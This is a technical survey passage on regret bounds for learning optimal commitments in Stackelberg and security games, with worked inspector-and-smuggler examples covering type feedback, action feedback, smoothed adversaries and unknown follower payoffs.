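The latest version of the paper corrects the definition of d₂, after GPT-5.6 helped identify an error. The May 2026 version compared types only two at a time, which is not enough. Suppose the leader must match the follower's action, there are three actions, and each of three types always takes a different one. She can keep her regret to 1/2 against two possible types, but only to 2/3 against three. With γ = 0.6, the old definition gave every class of rules a dimension of zero, which implied that a few pairs would always be enough. But if every context can have any of the three types and contexts never recur, she learns nothing useful from any number of pairs. The current proof considers together all the types that the remaining rules allow.

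The lower bound still compares types in pairs, so in this example it reflects none of the difficulty. The two bounds can also be far apart when there are only two types. Suppose type 1 comes with exactly one ship, type 2 comes with all the others, and the same ship almost never returns. After any number of nights with type 2, the next ship could still be the one that comes with type 1, so the algorithm keeps playing 1/2 and has a regret of 1/4 nearly every night. An inspector who always played 1/4 would almost never have regret.

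All of these results assume that the context determines the type completely. Balcan and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, in which there is no context and the types are independent random draws. If the leader plays the commitment that would have done best against the T followers she has met, it falls short of the best possible one by at most the order of

√(m log(mn²)/T),

plus a term for the chance of an unlucky sample. This holds even with infinitely many follower types.

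### Contexts with a little randomness

An adversary may control the contexts only approximately, a case between random contexts and contexts he controls exactly. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty study an adversary who picks a new distribution for each context after seeing everything so far. The distribution's density can be at most 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution. If σ = 1, every context is uniformly random, and as σ approaches 0, the adversary approaches full control. When the context is a number between 0 and 1, σ = 0.001 lets him confine it to an interval of width 0.001 but no narrower.

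This is enough to stop the bisection adversary. Suppose a hidden cutoff determines the type, and each night the inspector predicts the type that most of the remaining interval of possible cutoffs would assign to that night's context. Every mistake at least halves the interval. With σ = 0.001 and T = 10,000 nights, 24 mistakes make the interval narrower than σ/T = 10⁻⁷. After that, each night's context falls inside it with probability at most 1/T, so the inspector makes at most one more mistake in expectation. Each mistake adds at most 1/2 to her regret, so her expected regret is at most 25 × 1/2 = 12.5.

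The inspector can also keep her regret low when no cutoff is exactly right. She runs Hedge on ten million evenly spaced cutoffs, and her regret against the best of them is at most about 570. The best cutoff overall may lie between two neighbours on this grid, but it differs from them only for contexts that fall in the gap between those two. Over 10,000 nights, any given gap receives at most one context on average, and even the fullest gap is unlikely to contain many more than ten. Her total regret therefore stays below about 600.

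Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty prove a general result of this kind for predicting one of two labels. For a class with VC dimension d, the learner can keep her regret to the order of

√(Td ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)),

up to logarithmic factors, even if no rule is exactly right. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. The main obstacle is that an adaptive adversary can make each context depend on all the earlier ones. They get around it by showing that, with high probability, all T of his contexts belong to a larger set of independent uniform draws, with roughly 1/σ draws for each round. If few of these draws can fall where two similar rules disagree, few of the adversary's contexts can fall there either.

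*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) uses the same kind of adversary, and its results hold for any known comparison distribution, not only the uniform one. For example, an inspector could use the usual distribution of cargo weights. The assumption is plausible if the context is a measurement with some error, but not if smugglers can choose the exact number they declare.

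These theorems are about prediction, and Balcan and colleagues list extending them to structured Stackelberg games as future work. The inspector calculations show that the approach works for a single cutoff in a game with two types. A general theory would also have to account for differences between types that don't affect the leader's best commitment.

Another result by Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty applies more directly to the leader's problem, although it involves no contexts. Each round, a learner picks a number between 0 and 1, and the loss changes gradually with that number except at up to J jumps. If a smoothed adversary places the jumps, then with high probability every interval of width σ/√(TJ) contains jumps from at most about √(TJ) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

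The leader's loss in the earlier game with left, middle and right sites has this form, with J = 2, because each follower has two switching points. An adversary who could place these points exactly forced a regret of 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. With σ = 0.001, a grid of about 141,000 values of p is fine enough that few rounds have a jump between the best commitment and the nearest grid value. Hedge on this grid has a regret of at most about 490, and the jumps add on the order of 140, up to logarithmic factors. The simple grid that fails against exactly placed switching points therefore works when the points are slightly random.

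## Learning when the leader sees only the follower's action

The guarantees described so far require type feedback. With action feedback, the inspector still knows the K possible types and their payoffs, but she sees only which site each smuggler attacked and must infer how common each type is from the attacks. She can still keep her regret to order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if either the contexts or the types are random. This guarantee came ten years after the first one for action feedback.

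### Two commitments that reveal three frequencies

Add a third type to the inspection game, with a = b = 1. He values both sites equally, so he attacks whichever site the inspector searches less often. The commitments p = 0 and p = 1 lose 1 every night, which leaves three candidates:

| Probability p of searching A | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | attacks A, loss 3/4 | attacks B, loss 1/4 | attacks A, loss 3/4 |
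| 1/2 | attacks A, loss 1/2 | attacks B, loss 1/2 | attacks either, loss 1/2 |
| 3/4 | attacks A, loss 1/4 | attacks B, loss 3/4 | attacks B, loss 3/4 |

With only two sites, no single commitment can separate three types. But at p = 3/4 only type 1 attacks A, and at p = 1/4 only type 2 attacks B. Suppose 60% of attacks fall on A when the leader plays p = 3/4, and 30% fall on B when she plays p = 1/4. Then 60% of the smugglers are type 1, 30% are type 2, and the remaining 10% are type 3.

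She can use these frequencies to compute her loss at commitments she has never tried. At p = 0.6, for example, type 1 attacks A and the others attack B, so she would lose 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 a night.

### Barycentric spanners

In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues use the same idea for any number of sites and types. For each best-response region and each site, they record which of the K types attack that site as a vector of zeros and ones. In the inspection game, (1, 0, 0) means that only the first type attacks A at p = 3/4, and (0, 1, 0) means that only the second type attacks B at p = 1/4. The attack frequency for a vector is the sum of the frequencies of the types marked 1. So if one vector is a linear combination of others, its attack frequency is the same combination of theirs.

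At most K vectors are enough to produce all the others as linear combinations, but large coefficients magnify estimation errors. With a coefficient of 50, an error of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.5. A barycentric spanner is a set of vectors from the list that produces every other vector on it with coefficients between −1 and 1. In the inspection game, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) form one. For instance, types 1 and 3 attack A when p is between 1/4 and 1/2, and (1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1) − (0, 1, 0). The inspector doesn't need to estimate the frequency for (1, 1, 1), which is always 1 because every smuggler attacks somewhere.

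A spanner always exists. If the vectors span all K dimensions, the K of them that enclose the largest volume form a spanner. Replacing one of these K with another vector from the list multiplies the volume by the absolute value of the new vector's coefficient on the one it replaces. No replacement can increase the volume, so every coefficient is between -1 and 1.

### Why separate exploration costs T^(2/3)

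The inspector could also skip spanners, treat each candidate as a separate option, and run Hedge with estimated losses. If she plays a candidate she had a 0.2 probability of drawing, she records five times its loss, and she records 0 for the candidates she did not play. These estimates are correct on average. For losses between 0 and 1, the standard regret bound for this method is √(2TM ln M), where M is the number of candidates. Her expected losses at the three candidates all lie between 1/4 and 3/4, which halves the bound. Over 10,000 nights her regret is then at most about 128, compared with 74 for Hedge with type feedback.

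This works for three candidates but not for the 7 × 10^36 candidates in the earlier game with 10 sites and 5 types. The bound would be vacuous until the leader had played more than 10^39 rounds. A spanner for that game needs only five commitments, and the 2015 algorithm uses it as follows.

1. The leader divides the T rounds into Z blocks of equal length.
2. In each block she picks K rounds at random and plays one spanner commitment in each.
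3. In the other rounds she draws a candidate using Hedge's current weights.
4. At the end of the block she estimates every candidate's average loss in that block from the K spanner rounds, and updates the weights once.

The leader has to choose the spanner rounds at random, because an adversary who knew which rounds they were could send unusual types in exactly those rounds. The adversary must also fix the sequence of types in advance.

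Using more blocks increases the regret from exploration but reduces the regret from Hedge. With Z blocks, exploration adds regret of up to order KZ, since a spanner commitment may be a bad one. Hedge updates only Z times, and each update determines what the leader plays for T/Z rounds, so its regret is of order (T/Z) × √Z = T/√Z. The two balance when Z is of order T^(2/3), and both are then of order T^(2/3).

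The inspector's best choice over 10,000 nights is about 240 blocks, which keeps her regret to at most about 720. She learns from 480 nights and ignores the attacks on the other 9,520. The full bound of Balcan, Blum and colleagues is of order T^(2/3) nK log^(1/3)(nK). Ignoring the constant, this is about 36,500 for 10 sites, 5 types and 10,000 rounds, which is more than the leader could lose.

Harris and colleagues extended the method to games with contexts and again got regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. If the types are random, the leader can explore only at the start and then play the best commitment for her estimates, but if an adversary picks the types, she has to explore in every block.

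Both algorithms assume that the context can change the leader's payoffs but not the followers', an assumption that was unnecessary with type feedback. The cargo example satisfies it because v affects only the inspector's loss. Suppose instead that fog raised type 3's gain at A from 1 to 4. On foggy nights he would attack A whenever p is at most 0.8, so at p = 3/4 the attacks on A would come from both types 1 and 3. The inspector could then no longer average foggy and clear nights to estimate how common type 1 is. Harris and colleagues also limit these two guarantees to adversaries who cannot react to earlier play.

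### Making the problem linear

For games without contexts, Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion*, showed how to learn from every round. They describe each commitment by the vector of its losses against the K types. In the table above, p = 3/4 becomes (1/4, 3/4, 3/4). If qₖ is the frequency of type k and ℓₖ(p) is the loss against it, the leader's expected loss is the inner product

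ℓ₁(p)q₁ + ℓ₂(p)q₂ + … + ℓ_K(p)q_K.

The loss jumps as p changes, but it is linear in the vector. The leader knows the vector but not the frequencies, so she faces a linear bandit problem, in which a learner picks a vector each round and sees only its inner product with a hidden vector, possibly with noise. Here the frequencies make up the hidden vector. Every commitment gives her some information about them, so she doesn't need to set rounds aside for exploration.

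The algorithms they use for adversarial sequences require a convex set of vectors, but the vectors of actual commitments do not form one. For example, the vectors for p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 average to (1/2, 1/2, 3/4), and no single commitment gives this vector; p = 1/2 gives (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The inspector can achieve the average by tossing a coin between 1/4 and 3/4 and announcing the result. In general, Carathéodory's theorem implies that she can achieve any average by drawing from at most K + 1 commitments.

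With K types, the regret is at most

16 K^(3/2) √(T log T)

against an adversary who fixes the types in advance. This improved the rate from T^(2/3) to √T, up to a logarithmic factor, eight years after the first result.

### Adding contexts

In 2024 Harris and colleagues listed √T regret with contexts and action feedback as an open problem. They had tried the same reduction and arrived at a bandit problem for which they knew of no suitable algorithm. Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues solved it a year later. They used the finite list of candidates that Harris and colleagues had already defined for each context, because existing algorithms can handle a finite list that changes from round to round. In each round:

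1. The leader sees the context, lists the candidates for it, and computes the vector of each.
2. A linear contextual bandit algorithm, which accepts a new list of vectors every round, picks one of them.
3. She plays the commitment that has this vector.
4. She reports the payoff she received to the algorithm.

The followers' payoffs may now depend on the context. In the fog example, the vector for p = 3/4 is (1/4, 3/4, 3/4) on clear nights and (1/4, 3/4, 1/4) on foggy ones. The entries still refer to the same three types, so the leader can learn the types' frequencies from both kinds of night.

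If the types are random and an adversary picks the contexts, the regret is of order K√T log T. The bandit algorithm used here is OFUL ("optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear models"). It keeps a set of frequencies that are plausible given the payoffs so far, and picks the vector with the highest best-case payoff over that set.

With type feedback the inspector could play the best commitment for her current estimates, but this can fail when she sees only the smuggler's action. Suppose the true frequencies are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so her best commitment is 1/4, with a loss of 0.45. She starts with ten nights at 1/4, by chance meets only four smugglers of type 2, and estimates their share at 40%. With that estimate, 1/2 looks best, and its loss is 0.5. If type 3 goes to B when he is indifferent, then at p = 1/2 she sees 90% of attacks on B and cannot tell how many come from type 2 and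 how many from type 3. She never corrects her estimate, and each night she loses 0.05 more than she would at 1/4, or about 500 over 10,000 nights.

An optimistic inspector keeps playing 1/4 as long as type 2 might plausibly make up more than half of the smugglers. If type 2's true share is 40%, playing 1/4 is suboptimal, but her total loss is limited. By Hoeffding's inequality, she needs about 460 nights to rule out a share above one half with 99.99% confidence, and she loses 23 in total over those nights.

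That calculation assumes she uses the site of the attack. The published reduction uses only her realised payoff, which here is whether she caught the smuggler, and with that alone she would need about 1,840 nights to learn the same thing. She could instead use her expected loss for the site he attacked, which she knows. This removes the noise from her own random draw, and the guarantee still holds.

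When an adversary picks the types, there are no fixed frequencies to estimate, so the leader needs a different bandit algorithm. Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues use logdet-FTRL, which Liu, Wei and Zimmert published in 2023. It chooses a probability for each vector by minimising the estimated total loss plus a penalty. The penalty tends to infinity as her choices stop providing information about some combination of the types, so she always explores a little. The algorithm requires the lists of vectors to be independent draws from one distribution, which they are if the contexts are random. The regret is of order K^2.5 √T log T.

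The paper defines regret against the best policy in hindsight, but its proofs fix the benchmark policy before the random types or contexts are drawn. The guarantees therefore apply to the weaker benchmarks from the section on random types and contexts.

### Large constants and fast simulations

Despite the better growth rate, the upper bound on regret can still be large in a game of realistic length. With five types, the bound of Bernasconi and colleagues falls below the largest possible regret only after about 414,000 rounds, and the explicit bound in the proof for OFUL does so after about 420,000. For the inspector with three types and 10,000 nights, the formula of Bernasconi and colleagues gives about 25,000, while the calculation for separate exploration gave 720. The actual regret can be far lower than these upper limits.

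In simulations, OFUL learned much faster than its bound suggests. Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues tested it on random games with 4 follower types, 4 actions per player and contexts made up of two numbers, over T = 200 rounds and 10 runs. It clearly outperformed a leader who picks commitments at random. This is a weak baseline, but the earlier algorithm of Harris and colleagues cannot handle these games because the followers' payoffs depend on the context. In games that the earlier algorithm can handle, with 5 types and 2,000 rounds, OFUL did significantly better, even though the earlier algorithm had been tuned for the comparison. The contexts and types were random in all of these games, so the experiments do not test either algorithm against an adversary. They also do not include logdet-FTRL, which has the weaker guarantee.

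As with type feedback, the running time per round can be exponential, because the leader must list all the candidates for that round's context. She can save time if another program gives her a short list. If the list contains the best candidate with probability 1 − δ each round, using it adds regret of order δT. For example, a program that misses the best candidate 1% of the time could add regret on the order of 100 over 10,000 rounds.

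### Unknown leader payoffs, auctions and persuasion

So far the leader has known her own payoffs. Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues instead let her payoff from each pair of actions be a weighted sum of the d numbers in the context, with unknown weights. She still knows the followers' payoffs; in the next section, she knows her own payoffs but not theirs. Her expected payoff is again an inner product of a known vector and an unknown one. Each entry of the unknown vector is now the frequency of a type multiplied by one of the weights, so the vector has dKmn entries instead of K.

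The regret becomes dKmn√T log T for random types and (dKmn)^2.5 √T log T for random contexts. In a game the size of the one in the main simulation, the leader has to learn 128 numbers instead of 4. Only 36 of these are independent (32 weights and 4 frequencies), but the reduction does not use this fact.

The version with known payoffs also works outside Stackelberg games, because it only requires that the learner face one of K possible payoff functions each round. For example, a bidder might compete for several items at once in second-price auctions, where the winner of each item pays the highest competing bid. If the competing bids always follow one of K known patterns, those patterns correspond to follower types. The bidder sees only her own payoff, and the context can be anything affecting how much she values the items, such as the season.

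Another application is Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender with private information commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and a receiver of unknown type then acts on what he learns. Both applications have the same regret bounds as Stackelberg games, K√T log T and K^2.5 √T log T. The extension to unknown payoffs does not carry over.

For persuasion, Bernasconi and colleagues also showed how to avoid the long running times. The sender offers a menu of rules, and each receiver picks the one he prefers given his type. With a single receiver, this gives regret of order √T and needs only polynomial time per round.

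### Several followers in one round

An agency may face several attackers on the same night. Personnat and colleagues study N followers who arrive together, each with one of K types, when the types are random and there are no contexts. Each follower's payoff depends only on his own action and the leader's, so a smuggler is unaffected if others attack the same site. The leader's payoff lies between 0 and 1 however many followers there are.

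With N = 10 followers and K = 3 types, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations of types. Even with type feedback, a leader would need a very long time to estimate how common each combination is. But she only needs to know how well her commitments do. As with one follower, the regret depends only on the logarithm of the number of nonempty best-response regions, which is now at most on the order of (NKn²)^m. If she plays the commitment that would have done best against all the combinations seen so far, her regret is of order √(min{m, K^N}·T), up to logarithmic factors. If the followers' types are independent of one another, she can estimate each follower's type frequencies separately, which replaces K^N with NK, or 59,049 with 30. Her regret then nearly matches the earlier lower bound of order √(min{m, NK}·T).

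With action feedback, Personnat and colleagues offer two algorithms. One is the linear reduction with an entry for every combination of types, which gives regret of order K^N √T log T. The other treats each best-response region as a single option. Within a region the followers' responses do not depend on the exact commitment, so whatever the leader plays there tells her about every other commitment in it. She gives each region a score, which is the best estimated payoff in the region plus a margin that shrinks as she visits it more often, and she plays in the region with the highest score. The regret is of order

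√(m (NKn²)^m · T log T).

This general bound is much better than the linear reduction's when the leader has few actions. With ten followers, three types and two actions for everyone, the factor in front of √T, ignoring logarithms, is about 170, compared with 59,049 for the linear reduction. With ten leader actions, the general bound's factor is about 8 × 10^10, and the linear reduction is better. The inspector would do better than the general bound, because ten smugglers drawn from the same three types produce only four regions, as one does.

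The lower bound is the same as for type feedback, which leaves a large gap between the upper and lower bounds. Personnat and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can achieve √T regret with a factor polynomial in N, K and m. They expect the region-based approach to work against adversarial types too, but have not proved it.

### Attackers who strike several sites

In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, an adversary chooses how many attackers come each round, up to N, what types they are, and how many sites each one attacks, up to F (the attack intensity). For example, a poacher may set more snares in one season than in another. There are no contexts. With action feedback, the leader sees only the total number of attacks on each site, and the adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance.

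The K^N combinations of types don't cause trouble this time, because the leader's payoff is now the sum of her payoffs from the individual attacks. The only thing that matters about the attackers is how many of each type and intensity came, which is at most KF numbers. With ten attackers, three types and one site per attacker, there are three unknown numbers each round instead of 59,049.

The algorithm combines a barycentric spanner with learning from every round. The spanner now consists of d ≤ KF commitments whose payoff vectors produce those of all the other candidates. Write c(p) for the coefficients that produce candidate p, and g for the hidden vector of losses that the spanner commitments would have this round. The loss of candidate p is then the inner product of c(p) and g. The leader draws a commitment p, observes its loss ℓ, and estimates g by

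ĝ = S⁻¹ c(p) ℓ,

where S is the average of the matrix c(p)c(p)ᵀ over her random draw. Since ℓ is the inner product of c(p) and g, the average of ĝ is S⁻¹Sg = g. A single observed payoff therefore gives her an unbiased estimate of the loss of every candidate, which she uses to update exponential weights as in Hedge.

This works only if S is invertible and the estimates do not become too large, so in each round the leader plays a random spanner commitment with a small probability γ. Because she also learns from all the other rounds, γ can shrink in proportion to 1/√T. The inspector would explore on about 190 of 10,000 nights and 1,900 of a million, compared with 480 and about 10,300 when exploration is done in separate blocks.

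Chen and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

4NF √(dT log M),

where M is the number of candidates, if the leader chooses how to explore in the best way. With ties in the leader's favour, M does not depend on T, so the bound contains no logarithm of T. They also prove a lower bound of N√T/(4√3), which holds even if she learns the types and intensities after every round. So √T is the right rate for this problem.

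They point out that logdet-FTRL can break down in their setting, because its penalty has no finite value if every commitment's payoff vector lies in a lower-dimensional space. The same can happen in the inspection game with the earlier smuggler who values both sites twice as much as type 1, since no commitment can distinguish that smuggler from type 1. Using only d dimensions avoids the problem.

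The algorithm must keep a weight for each of M candidates, and M can reach about 5 × 10^15 with 10 sites and 5 types. Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small game with two sites, two types and two intensities. The mix of attackers changed every 250 rounds, but the best commitment stayed the same throughout, so the test was much easier than the adversarial setting in the theorem.

### The rates side by side

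The table gives upper bounds on regret, except in the last row, where linear regret is unavoidable. It leaves out constants, and also logarithms in the row for N followers with random types.

| Contexts | Types | Type feedback | Action feedback | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | adversarial | √(KT) | K^1.5 √(T log T) | Daskalakis and Syrgkanis; Bernasconi and colleagues |
| none | random, N followers | √(min{m, K^N}·T) | min{K^N, √(m(NKn²)^m)}·√T | Personnat and colleagues |
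| none | adversarial, up to N followers who attack up to F sites each | NF√(KFT) | NF√(KFT log M) | Chen and colleagues |
| adversarial | random | K√(T log T) | K√T log T | Harris and colleagues; Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues |
| random | adversarial | √(KT log T) + K | K^2.5 √T log T | Harris and colleagues; Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues |
| adversarial | adversarial | T | T | Harris and colleagues |

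## Learning when the payoffs of the types are unknown

In every result so far, the leader knows the payoffs of each possible type of follower. An inspector without this knowledge cannot draw up a table of losses and does not know that 1/4 and 3/4 are the commitments to compare. She has to find the switching points by trying commitments and watching where the smugglers go.

### One follower with unknown payoffs

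Suppose first that the same smuggler comes every night and cares only about that night's result. He attacks A as long as p is at most a/(a+b), so this is the only number the inspector needs. She can find it by repeated halving, starting at p = 1/2, then trying 3/4 if he attacks A and 1/4 if he attacks B, and so on.

Suppose she knows that a and b are whole numbers from 1 to 10. The switching point is then a fraction with a denominator of at most 20, and any two such fractions are at least 1/380 apart. After nine nights she has narrowed it down to an interval 1/512 wide, which can contain only one such fraction. If a = 3 and b = 1, her total payoff over these nine nights is about 4 lower than if she had played 3/4 throughout, and she incurs no further regret. In general, the number of nights is proportional to B, the number of bits per payoff.

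With more than two leader actions, the boundary between two best-response regions is a flat surface instead of a single point. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala gave the first algorithm for this case in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2009). The leader takes two commitments that draw different responses and repeatedly halves the segment between them until she finds a point on a boundary. She then finds enough other boundary points nearby to determine the whole surface. This takes on the order of mB trials for each boundary, and there are at most n(n−1)/2 boundaries.

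She also needs a first commitment inside each region, and Letchford and colleagues find these by trying commitments at random. If the smallest region makes up a share V of all commitments, this search adds on the order of (n log n)/V trials. The smuggler in the earlier example goes to a harmless third site only when p is between 0.742 and 0.748, so random trials would take 167 nights on average to see him go there. With 32-bit payoffs, the interval could be narrow enough to require billions of nights.

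Halving finds this interval much faster. If he attacks A below it and B above it, the inspector tries 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, and on the seventh night she plays 0.7421875 and he goes to the third site. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, showed how to do without the random search in games of any size. For each follower action, the leader keeps track of the largest region that the known boundaries allow, and she tests its corners. If the follower takes the same action at every corner, he takes it everywhere inside, because best-response regions are convex. If he does something else at one of them, she has discovered a new region. The total number of trials is of order

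mn²B + n·C(m+n, m),

where C(m+n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of m+n. The size of the smallest region no longer appears.

This guarantee needs strong assumptions, which *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) drops. At a corner, the follower is often indifferent between several actions, and Peng and colleagues let the algorithm choose which one he takes. Bacchiocchi and colleagues instead have the leader test a commitment just inside the corner, where the follower is no longer indifferent and his response reveals his best action.

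They also found that the older algorithm can need exponentially many trials if it starts a search from a random commitment that happens to lie extremely close to a boundary. Their leader draws these commitments from a finite grid, which limits how close they can be. The grid must still be fine enough that she is unlikely to land exactly on a boundary. With probability at least 1 − δ, she finds an optimal commitment after on the order of

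n²(m⁷B log(1/δ) + C(m+n, m))

trials, up to logarithmic factors.

### Why some games need exponentially many trials

The term C(m+n, m) is polynomial if either m or n is fixed. If both grow, it becomes huge, reaching about 138 billion when each player has 20 actions. Peng and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in m.

In their proof, the follower has one action that is very valuable to the leader. She knows everything about his payoffs except a secret set containing half of her m actions. He takes the valuable action only if she plays each action in the set with a probability very close to 2/m and hardly ever plays the others. At all other commitments, his response does not depend on the secret set, so a failed trial rules out at most one possibility. There are 184,756 possible sets for m = 20 and about 138 billion for m = 40. Aiming for an approximately optimal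 commitment doesn't help, because the leader gets almost nothing extra until she finds the right set.

Security games avoid this problem, even though m, the number of possible rosters, can run into the millions. In 2014, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, gave the first algorithm for these games that needs only polynomially many trials. The leader works with the coverage probabilities of the n sites and never guards a site that the follower has not yet attacked. Guarding a site he ignores even when it is unguarded would be a waste, and if he does attack it, she has found a new region.

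Their algorithm needs on the order of n^6.5 (log(n/(εδ)) + L) trials to come within ε of the best payoff with probability 1 − δ, where L is roughly n times the number of bits per payoff. Peng and colleagues later needed only about n³B trials, because in a security game one test can replace testing every corner of a region. To check whether the region for site i is complete, the leader guards i as heavily as the region allows and leaves unguarded every site the follower has never attacked. No other strategy in the region makes those sites more attractive relative to i, so if the follower still attacks i, he won't prefer any of them elsewhere in the region.

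For 10 sites and 32-bit payoffs, n³B is 32,000, still a large number of attacks. Letchford and colleagues concede that the losses during learning may be too high in real security applications, but suggest they might be more acceptable in electronic commerce.

### Several types when the leader sees only actions

Bollini and colleagues study K types whose payoffs and frequencies are unknown. The types are drawn independently at random, there are no contexts, and the benchmark is the best commitment for the true frequencies. The paper constructs games in which the leader, under action feedback, can do little better than guess.

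The leader has three actions, so her commitments form a triangle. Halving its sides b times divides it into 4^b small triangles of equal size. One of these is special, but the leader does not know which. The follower has four actions, and the leader earns 1 if he takes the fourth and 0 otherwise. All three types take the fourth action if her commitment is in the special triangle.

Outside the special triangle, each type takes one of the other three actions. If the leader faced only one type, its response would help her, because it depends on which side of the triangle her commitment lies. But the types have the same payoffs with the labels of these three actions rotated, so at any commitment outside the triangle each type takes a different one. Since the types are equally common, she sees each of the three actions a third of the time at every such commitment, and so cannot learn from her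 observations whether she is getting closer to the triangle.

With b = 10, there are about a million small triangles. A commitment at a point where six of them meet tests all six at once, since ties go in her favour. After 43,690 rounds she has therefore tested at most a quarter of them. If the special triangle is chosen at random, she has at least a 3/4 chance of having earned nothing so far, and her expected regret is more than 32,000. Whatever algorithm she uses, some triangle must therefore cause at least this much regret.

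Bollini and colleagues state the result for payoffs of B bits. For any algorithm, there is a game and a number of rounds T of order 2^(2B) such that the regret is also of order 2^(2B). The numbers of actions and types stay the same as B grows, so only the precision of the payoffs makes the game hard. No algorithm can therefore guarantee regret polynomial in B. They give the example of B = 32, where the bound is of order 2^64.

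That figure depends on how one counts bits. The construction with b halvings needs payoffs with b + 1 binary digits after the point, so 32 digits allow 31 halvings and 2^62 triangles. But Bollini and colleagues define B as the total number of bits in a fraction's numerator and denominator. Under this definition, 32 bits allow only 14 halvings and 2^28 triangles, because their proof loses a constant factor in the exponent. Even then, the regret is more than 8 million over 11 million rounds.

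The construction also does not show that security games are this hard, because in a security game the appeal of a site depends only on how heavily the leader guards it. In the construction, the appeal of the same follower action depends on a different leader action for each type.

In the inspection game, the inspector can still learn from attacks even if she knows nobody's payoffs. Suppose 60% of smugglers are of type 1 and the rest are of type 2. The share of attacks on A is 100% when p is below 1/4, 60% when p is between 1/4 and 3/4, and 0% when p is above 3/4. Guarding A more never makes a smuggler more likely to attack it, so this share can only fall as p rises. She can therefore find each drop by binary search, as long as she repeats each commitment for enough nights to measure the share.

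### Regret in one fixed game

In their abstract, Bollini and colleagues write that "no-regret is unattainable" under action feedback. They use the usual definition of no-regret. By that definition, the theorem does not support the claim for a fixed game, because it covers only numbers of rounds too small for the leader to search all the triangles.

In the example with b = 10, about 175,000 well-chosen points touch every small triangle. The leader can try them one after another and stay at the first one where the follower takes his fourth action. Her regret is then at most about 175,000, however long she plays. Over a billion rounds, that is less than 0.0002 per round.

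A similar argument works for any game with B-bit payoffs. There are only finitely many such payoffs, so the possible types and the corners of their regions are also finite in number. A leader who knows B, as Bollini and colleagues assume, can list all these corners and treat each one as a separate option. As in the earlier bandit calculation, her regret is of order √(TM log M), where M is the number of corners. M is extremely large, but it doesn't depend on T, so her average regret tends to zero.

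The leader cannot have one guarantee that holds for all games with the same numbers of actions and types, however precise their payoffs. For any T, an adversary can choose b large enough that her expected regret is at least 3T/4. The earlier guarantees for known payoffs avoid this problem because they don't depend on B.

### Learning in epochs when the leader sees the type

Type feedback makes a much better guarantee possible, even though it now only lets the leader tell types apart. For example, she may learn which gang a smuggler belongs to, but she still has to discover what each gang wants.

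The algorithm of Bollini and colleagues runs in epochs. Each epoch has an error level ε, which starts at 1/K, and a set of commitments the leader has not yet discarded.

1. The leader plays any remaining commitment for on the order of 1/ε² rounds and estimates the frequency of each type to within ε.
2. She sets aside every type whose estimated frequency is below 2ε, unless she has already learned its regions.
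3. For each remaining type that is new to her, she learns its best-response regions with the procedure of Bacchiocchi and colleagues, testing only commitments she has not discarded.
4. She estimates how good each remaining commitment is, and discards those that fall short of the best by more than a margin of order Kε.
5. She halves ε and starts the next epoch.

Suppose three types have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. The error levels are 1/3, 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on, so the thresholds in step 2 are 2/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/12. If her estimates are accurate, the inspector learns the first type's switching point in the second epoch, the second type's in the third, and the third type's in the fourth.

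Setting rare types aside saves a lot of time. To see how a type responds to a commitment, the leader has to repeat the commitment until a follower of that type comes. Letchford and colleagues had already extended their algorithm to several types in this way, but their leader learns about all of them, so the number of rounds grows in inverse proportion to the frequency of the rarest. If one type comes once in 10,000 nights, each test of it takes about 10,000 nights. In the newer algorithm, a type she sets aside has a frequency of at most 3ε, so ignoring it lowers her expected payoff by at most 3ε a round. The types she studies have a frequency of at least ε, so a test takes on the order of 1/ε rounds.

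These lengths explain the regret. An epoch takes on the order of 1/ε² + C/ε rounds, where C depends on the game but hardly on T. Every commitment she plays has survived the previous epoch, so it costs her on the order of Kε a round. The epoch therefore adds regret of order

K/ε + KC.

The first term doubles from one epoch to the next, so the last epoch contributes about half of its sum. Since the estimates alone take 1/ε² rounds, 1/ε is never much larger than √T. The number of epochs is of order log T, so the total is of order K√T + KC log T, up to logarithmic factors. Bollini and colleagues state the first term as K²√T because they use a looser bound on the number of epochs.

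For fixed m, this matches the √T lower bound that Personnat and colleagues proved for known payoffs. The number of bits affects only the second term, which grows polynomially with it. But C grows exponentially with m, and the lower bound of Peng and colleagues implies that this is unavoidable for some games. The leader may have to explore up to K^m n^(2m) regions separately, which is about 10^27 for 5 types and 10 actions per player.

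The constants in the bound matter even in small games. The proof shows that the commitments that survive an epoch are within 14Kε of the best one. For the inspector with three types and a 5% chance of failure, this bound stays above 1 for the first 10,000 nights, so it guarantees nothing until then. Her actual losses may be much lower than the bound.

### How much the type is worth

In the game with a million small triangles, a leader who knows the payoffs can play in the special triangle from the first round. She has no regret, so seeing the types would not help her. If she doesn't know which triangle is special, seeing the types helps her enormously.

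Suppose the leader uses only type 1's responses. His action shows which side of the special triangle her commitment is on. If she always plays the centre of gravity of the area where the triangle could still be, each response rules out at least 4/9 of that area. She needs one extra observation to learn whether the special triangle points up or down, and then at most 24 more to find it. Since type 1 comes every third round on average, this takes about 75 rounds. With action feedback, her expected regret could exceed 32,000.

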